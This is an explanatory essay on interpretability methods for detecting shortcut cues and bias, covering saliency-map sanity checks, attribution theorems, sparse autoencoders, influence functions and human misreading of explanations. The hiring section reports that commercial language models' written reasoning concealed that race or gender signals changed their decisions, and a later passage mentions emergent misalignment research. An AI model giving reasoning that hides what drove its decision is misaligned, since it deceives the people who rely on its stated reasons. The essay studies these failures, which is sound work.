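The map showed which cue the model used, but finding the cue's source required knowing how the pictures were collected. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that they came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

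The deep network also had a shortcut, which the team missed when they looked through its maps by hand. Software had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The team noticed only after a program had grouped similar maps. Changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output.

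### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
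|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed clearly |
| GradCAM (a coarse map based on the last convolutional layer) | Changed clearly |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | The object stayed visible, but positive and negative values became scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation, and its combination with GradCAM | Hardly changed |

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient maps differed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the digits.

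Part of the reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which gives every black pixel a score of zero. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore show a digit whatever the model's weights are. Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and needs no training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because if a photograph contains only a bird, an outline of the bird looks right whether the method has found the cue or merely traced the edges. Passing the test also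 doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

### Hiding the cue from the user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues came closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty.

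To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model "spurious" if this moved more than 85% of the images to the planted class, and "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the averages for the tag in hand X-rays:

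| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, with a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model with normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when a user knows to look at tagged images (top row). But they also highlight it to some extent when the model ignores it (middle row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

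The bottom row represents a user who has never heard of the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers are less clear, because on the study's own scale three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two models. But a real user wouldn't have a normal model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, but it too relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

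For the blurred background, all four methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

They tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how much the prediction depends on it. This detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but not the blur, and it did not reveal cues for which nobody had supplied examples. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It returned more images with the planted cue, but only if the user started from an image containing it.

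Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half of them had trained a model before. The median ratings for models that relied on a planted cue were:

| What people saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

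Explanations made people more cautious even without a warning, but the only people who rejected the faulty model were those who had been warned and shown concept activation. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since among people without a warning, seeing influential training images also lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3.

### A theorem about attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, no rule based on certain attribution scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline:

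Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The questions are about what happens near the current input. Suppose someone wants to know whether the model behaves in way A or way B as one feature varies within a distance δ of its present value. A might mean that the output stays flat, and B that it rises. There are two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values further away. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour near that value with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large neural networks. Then any rule for choosing between A and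 B from the attribution score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of answering B when B is true, and specificity is the chance of answering A when A is true, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit without looking at the model.

Suppose a model's only input is income, the baseline is zero income, and the chance of approval is 40% at zero and 60% at the applicant's income. Completeness requires income's score to be 20 points. But at the applicant's income, the approval curve might be rising steadily, have already levelled off at 60%, or be falling from a peak of 80%. All three curves give the same score, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning a little more would help, hurt or make no difference.

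The theorem is about the worst case, so attribution might still work for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, which few people want to know about, but the theorem extends to groups of features, such as all the pixels of a tag.

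The result leaves several options open. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also just try different values. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether varying one feature within δ can move the output by at least ε. With n random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

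1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92% sensitivity. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 trials for ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark.

The theorem also applies only to people who rely on the score alone. Lapuschkin's team used their map as a hint, then tested it by cutting out the tag.

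Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For instance, equally good models for the lender can rely on either late rent or late phone bills, so a faithful ranking must change from one model to the other. It can stay stable only by leaving the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete.

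### Proposing cues automatically

If people can test a cue once they think of it, a program might do the thinking. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system that does this for models that classify text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system keeps the patterns that go together with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
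3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the meaning. The short program checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
4. The system measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

They tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system picked out ten patterns, and the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, had an odds ratio of about 10 with its associated label, yet neither model used it. So a strong link in the data is not enough to show that a model relies on it.

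On film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the patterns were words of praise or criticism, which are central to the task. But the result is hard to interpret, because a rewrite that has to preserve the opinion will presumably replace one word of praise with another, so the prediction should hardly change even if the model relies on such words.

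The test on sentence pairs mostly recovered shortcuts that researchers already knew, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because those shortcuts were known. A test on toxic comments is better evidence that the system can find cues without being told about them. The system found patterns for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, without seeing those labels. It also listed derogatory language, which many people would consider a proper sign of a toxic comment, so a person still has to decide which cues are shortcuts.

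The system can't find cues, such as topic or style, that don't fit into a short program. Its rewrites can also change other things along with the pattern, and in a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 did not keep the correct label.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in image-search models without altering any inputs. Their system captions every image in a collection, extracts the features mentioned, and compares how often each appears in the top results and in the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "person" with the model AIMv2, Asian women were over-represented in the top results by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. Of the 15 associations that they could check in a second collection, 14 went in the same direction. Across their tests, 16 such features predicted top-ranked images with an average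 AUC of 0.93.

The captions don't have to be accurate to show the direction of a difference. If the captioning model mentions a smile for 70% of smiling people and 10% of others, a true difference of 20 percentage points will appear as (0.7 − 0.1) × 20, or 12 points. This assumes that the error rates are the same for the top results as for the rest, which may not hold if, for example, the top results are sharper photographs.

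A difference in frequency also doesn't prove that the model responds to smiles. People may smile more in well-lit portraits, and the model may be responding to the good lighting instead. Changing only the smile in a photograph and running the search again would help separate the two effects.

### Detectors that disagree

Some cues, such as race in an X-ray, have a name but are hard to edit, so researchers look for traces of them in a network's internal features instead. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, ran 13 detectors of this kind on features from several networks for two collections of chest X-rays. Three of the detectors also raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut, so the table gives the counts with and without them:

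| Trait | CheXpert, all 13 | CheXpert, without the three | MIMIC-CXR, all 13 | MIMIC-CXR, without the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 | 5–6 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Age | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 | 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 | 5 | 2 of 10 |

An auditor's conclusion could depend on which detector they chose. Simple models trained to predict a trait from the features detected sex but not race, while a clustering method detected both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that different detectors pick up the two traits because networks encode sex in a simple way and race more diffusely. The cut-off points may matter just as much. Within every network, the same detectors flagged age and race, which would be a strange coincidence if the pattern showed how the network encodes each trait. Kim and colleagues had also predicted race from similar features.

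The team recommends counting how many detectors agree. On artificial data, requiring agreement from at least seven of the 12 produced no false alarms, but it would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detectors flagged. Even agreement among all 12 would show only that a network encodes a trait, not that the network uses it. Each detector also needs labels for the trait being tested, so this method can't find a cue that nobody thought to record.

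### Cues that nobody can name

The photographer's tag is the best evidence that an explanation can reveal a cue nobody suspected. But the tag was easy to recognise because it was visible, stayed in one part of the picture, and obviously had nothing to do with horses. A blurred background isn't confined to one part of the picture, and a map that highlights a patient's lungs looks reassuring even if the network is responding to the scanner's settings. With cues like these, a map is more likely to confirm what readers already believe than to make them suspicious.

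Systems that propose cues can search much more widely, but only among cues that a caption or a short program can express. They would suit the lender's network well. A language model that read the loan descriptions might propose "mentions a local place", and deleting all the place names at once would show that the scores depend on them, but not where that dependence came from.

The race signal in X-rays is a harder case because nobody can describe the cue well enough to propose it or edit it in the images. Some researchers therefore look for cues in the network's internal activity with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which don't require anyone to name the cue first.

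## Does looking inside neural networks, or back at their training data, do better?

A cue that is spread across an image, like the effect of a scanner's settings, may take a more compact form inside the network. Researchers can record the numbers that the network's units output, called activations, and look for patterns in them. They can also change the activations while the network runs, which is often easier than changing only one thing in an X-ray. These methods address the cue question. Other methods trace an output back to training examples, which brings researchers closer to answering the source question.

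### Probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some trait of the input. The extra layers that predicted race from the features of chest X-ray networks were probes of this kind. They showed that the networks encoded race, but not whether the networks used it in their predictions.

A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose someone replaces all the weights in the lender's text-reading network with random numbers. The word "cannery" still produces its own pattern of activations, so a probe could learn to tell district B from district A using information that was already in the text.

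In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes beat guessing at every layer of the real model, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result at any layer from those of the random copies. In another test, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names. The vectors that the model assigns to words before any processing already accounted for about 45% of the variation. The later layers of the trained model did better than random layers, so the model had learned some geography there, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

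### Sparse autoencoders

A probe, like the shortcut detectors for X-ray networks, finds only a trait that someone thought to look for. Reading the units one at a time often fails too, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can represent more features than they have units because each feature has its own direction, a particular combination of activations.

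A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes the activations x from one part of the original network, converts them into a much longer list of feature values z, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each v is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts the directions along with W, b and c. The loss is

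‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly by giving the first feature a value of 3 and the second a value of 4, or by giving the third a value of 5. The feature values add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses only the third feature.

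A person or a language model names a feature based on the inputs that activate it most. If those inputs are all sentences about women, the feature may stand for "female".

### Changing a feature and watching the output

A name doesn't show that the network uses the feature. For that, researchers change the feature's value during a run and measure the effect:

effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

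Here m is a measure of the output, such as the score for "nurse", a is the feature's normal value, and a′ is its new value. Setting a′ to zero deletes the feature. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually estimate all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient of m with respect to each feature by the change, a′ − a.

Deleting a feature that the network uses may have no effect, just like deleting the bus or the cannery from a loan application, because another part of the network does the same job.

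### A classifier that confused nurses with women

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used deletions to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

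The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it followed gender for about three-quarters of the male nurses and female professors.

The researchers used a method they call SHIFT, in which sparse autoencoders helped them find 67 features with a large effect on the classifier's decisions. They read the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One group, for example, promoted words associated with women. The researchers deleted all 55 features and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the original biographies with those features still missing.

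| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 individual units instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to 50% without learning from any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The method that used 55 individual units did much worse, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing those units with the balanced data.

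Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove an unwanted cue that nobody knew about in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they planted the cue and judged the features themselves. The result would be more convincing if people who didn't know the cue was gender had made the same choices. Gender is also an easy case, since few people think it should count as evidence that someone is a nurse. People might disagree about whether a feature for "attended a religious college" should count as evidence.

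The features don't show why all the professors in the training set were men. The researchers had selected the biographies that way, but a university that hired only men as professors could have produced the same data.

Marks and colleagues used a small language model, Pythia-70M. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with three language models and a faster way of selecting features. It reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's, with fewer features and much less computing time, especially for large models.

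### Hiring decisions and written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared reading this reasoning with editing the models' activations. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate.

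The interview rates were nearly equal with simple prompts. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Adding details about Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

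The gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but adding a top 10% requirement to the prompt brought them back.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any of these cases. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where Black candidates and women had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 résumés, changing only the signal of race or gender changed the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged this. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for hard problems that a model can solve only by working through the steps. But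 a model can easily make up a plausible reason to reject a résumé.

To reduce the gaps, they looked for the direction in each model's activations that separates the groups. They averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u of length one. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed its activations v at every layer to

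v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of the activations along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 5 along this direction and the other averages 1, the edit moves every résumé to 3.

The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit had little effect on most of the models' other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The edit required access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks used open models such as Mistral and Gemma, but the evidence about unfaithful reasoning comes from commercial models.

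The edit also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race through membership in a college's alumni group. Models preferred candidates from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to those from Georgetown or Emory, and neutralising the race direction reduced this gap. The researchers had found that direction using a separate set of artificial prompts, so the result is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it, even though a college can also signal prestige or region.

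It is still unclear why the models had this preference. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused it, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted that language. Other possible causes include the text the models learned from and later training meant to prevent discrimination.

### Using a network's mistakes to find the cue

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits to look for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a way to use an image classifier's mistakes to find a cue that isn't known in advance. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land.

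They first split the network's activations into about ten "concepts" per class, using a method that only allows concepts to be added together, never subtracted. They then took pictures that the network had misclassified and nudged the activations in the direction that would correct the mistake:

a′ = a − d∇L

Here a is the original activations, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and d is the step size. If the network misclassified a waterbird in front of bamboo as a landbird, the correction should remove "vegetation". If it failed to recognise a landbird on a beach, the correction should add "vegetation". The concept's score is the average of the rate at which corrections add it to missed landbirds and the rate at which they remove it from birds wrongly classified as landbirds. Each rate is a net figure, so changes in the opposite direction count against it. With rates of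 70% and 60%, the score would be 0.65. The researchers treated concepts scoring above 0.55 as likely shortcuts and deleted them.

On Waterbirds, accuracy for the group with the most errors rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Deleting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the choice of concepts mattered. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the misleading cue. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random deletions gave an average of 45.4%, but the results varied so widely that this comparison doesn't show much.

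The concepts from CelebA also correlated only weakly with gender. They seemed to represent the length and shape of the hair, which often differ by gender but have nothing to do with being blond. An auditor who tested only for gender might have missed them.

The method needs enough mistakes to study and correct labels to identify them. If a lender's records wrongly count some defaulters as reliable borrowers, the network will appear to make a mistake whenever it correctly identifies one of them. The corrections would then push the network towards wrong answers. Vitry and colleagues also tested the method only on datasets with a known misleading cue, and used such data to choose the 0.55 threshold.

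### Looking for hypotheses in text

Sparse autoencoders can also suggest patterns for social scientists to investigate. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model first converts each document into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns that list into features. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate a feature with documents that don't activate it, and describes the difference in words.

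The description is only a hypothesis, since the language model may have described some other feature that the documents share. Movva and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with known answers. For real texts, they used a language model to mark which held-back documents fitted each description, then tested whether those marks predicted the outcome. Similarly, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked new people to rate real mug shots for grooming. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also combines the search for hypotheses with formal tests of the many hypotheses it produces.

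*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are the right tool for finding concepts that nobody has thought of. Simpler methods are often as good when researchers already know the concept, but are poor at listing unknown ones.

If the lender used its network's risk scores as the outcome, the method could suggest cues for the lender to test. If it used recorded defaults instead, the lender would learn about a pattern in its records, which its network might or might not use. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adds a way to account for factors that researchers specify, such as an applicant's income. That can help with the source question, but only for recorded confounders.

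### Meaningful features in meaningless networks

The strongest reason to doubt sparse autoencoders is that they find plausible features even in networks with random weights. Some saliency maps have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature and used the description to predict which words would activate it. In many settings, especially for the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

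The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests the autoencoders were picking up structure in the text, which a random network preserves as long as each word keeps the same numbers.

Heap and colleagues also found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. So training did make a difference, but the scores didn't reflect it. A feature for a single word can still be useful. For example, SHIFT might work quite well by deleting features for "she" and "her".

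In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In some versions, they fixed the feature directions at random values or let them move only slightly. These versions did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's output.

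They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, an autoencoder could easily miss a cue that affects only a small group of people.

Features also depend on the random numbers that an autoencoder starts with. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B from different starting numbers, only about 30% of the features were the same. Two auditors examining the same network could therefore get largely different lists of features.

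None of this undermines SHIFT's results, because Marks and colleagues measured how well the classifier did on balanced biographies, not how sensible the features looked. Deleting features made it far more accurate for female professors and male nurses, whether or not those features are the network's "true" ones. But random directions did so well at targeted changes that the experiment would be worth repeating with an autoencoder whose directions are random.

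### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues took their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers thousands of small regions. If an analyst tests 1,000 of them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond by luck.

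Méloux and colleagues think that research on the insides of networks needs similar controls. They recommend running the same analysis on randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as high as the real one. If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The controls are cheap, since even 20 random networks can give a p-value below 0.05 and nobody has to retrain the model.

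A deeper problem is that several explanations may fit the same network. In an example from the paper, two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. "The network uses only A" and "the network uses only B" both reproduce its behaviour exactly. They are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which wouldn't happen if the network used only B. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that it uses only A. Researchers knew where to intervene in this tiny network, but in a large one they may not know which combination of changes would separate the explanations.

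Méloux and colleagues answer the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, by noting that many of the improvements so far, such as comparing results with random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. They don't deny that a network implements one particular algorithm that researchers can discover, as some believe, but they point out that those researchers would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. They exempt exploratory work, which only has to produce hypotheses. That seems right, since an autoencoder that turns up a real cue is useful even if most of the other candidates are worthless, provided someone tests them.

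### Tracing an output to its training examples

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one example had been missing from the training data. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the case someone wants to explain. Each gradient, ∇L, measures how changing the network's parameters would affect the loss on that example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from z also reduces the loss on z′, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Removing an example shifts a parameter further where the curve is shallow, because the shift raises the loss on the other examples less.

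Suppose a simple model predicts the same loss for every bad loan, the average of ten past losses. Nine were $10,000 and one was $20,000, so it predicts $11,000. The $20,000 loss is $9,000 above the prediction. With squared error as the loss function, the method estimates in one calculation, without retraining, that removing this loan would lower the prediction by a tenth of that gap, or $900. The real change would be $1,000.

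Retraining a large network once for each example is impractical, but its Hessian is also too big to calculate. A network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian with 121 trillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, some of which leave out the curvature altogether. The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. Confirming the influence scores by retraining models also takes a lot of computing, about 5,700 hours on graphics processors in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

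Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of those ten sentences contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a keyword search found matching sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. When the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, the top sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, but someone looking for the source of a particular claim would often get the wrong documents.

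### Can tracing find biased records?

The clearest recent result on bias comes from Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli's *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026). They took nearly 12,000 images of handwritten fours and nines and deliberately relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a network on this data and calculated which training images had contributed most to its mistakes on new images. At one threshold, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070) and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones (roughly 40).

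They also changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in a collection of chest X-rays. The images with wrong labels again tended to have higher scores. But the errors were random within one class and didn't fall more heavily on women or one racial group, so the study doesn't test the kind of bias that worries most people. The method also relied on test images with correct labels, which a hospital may not have if its staff make the same mistakes in every patient's records.

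*IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how each training example affects the loss for privileged and unprivileged groups, then adjusts the examples' weights to reduce the gap. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) instead changes a small number of training labels to see whether biased labelling could have altered the decision about one person. It reports that influence functions were slower and less effective at choosing which labels to change.

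Tracing can't pick out the lender's false records if the model's only input is the district. In World 1, 50 of the 450 records showing no default in district A are false. All 450 have the same input and the same label, so they have the same influence score. The scores are also the same in all three worlds, like any other measurement on the model. The mislabelled nines stood out because they still looked like nines. The lender's false records might stand out in the same way if the table also included missed payments, since an account with six missed payments and no default looks odd.

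Tracing is still more useful for finding where a bias comes from than any other method that works from the network, because it produces a list of records to check. A lender with several million accounts could start by checking the few hundred that most affected a surprising score.

Outsiders usually can't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, because companies rarely publish that data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied why training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. The models' training texts were not public, so the researchers searched a similar public collection. They found the kind of text that may have been responsible, but couldn't tell whether the models had been trained on those documents or whether the documents had caused the behaviour.

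Different tracing methods can also give different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports a claim they already want to make about the data. A lender that wanted to blame district B's branch might try several methods and publish only the list that featured B's accounts. Anyone with the bank statements could check those accounts, but they would also need to know about the lists the lender left out.

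## Do people read their own expectations into explanations?

A lender that tries several tracing methods and publishes only the most convenient list is deliberately misleading people. Honest people can make a similar mistake without noticing, because curves, saliency maps and lists of features all have to be interpreted. Researchers can measure how well people interpret them by planting a fault and counting how many people find it, or by giving many analysts the same data and comparing their answers.

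### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists US census data from 1994, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model. Six got a generalised additive model with readable curves, and five got SHAP scores for a model made of many decision trees.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. A change like this is easy to see on a graph. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people are high earners, and so are 10 of the 30 people aged 38. The change adds about 25 high earners at that age, which raises the share of high earners among 38-year-olds from 33% to 64%.

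The data scientists answered a question about each of six problems, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success:

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on data from 1994 may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some high earners' ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
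| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed fewer than three problems, but they rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on the ages and was satisfied when the result matched SHAP's, although both results came from the same altered data.

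The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw real explanations. The rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. The scrambled explanations lowered people's confidence in the model. But the researchers found no significant difference in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. One person who saw a scrambled version said that a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

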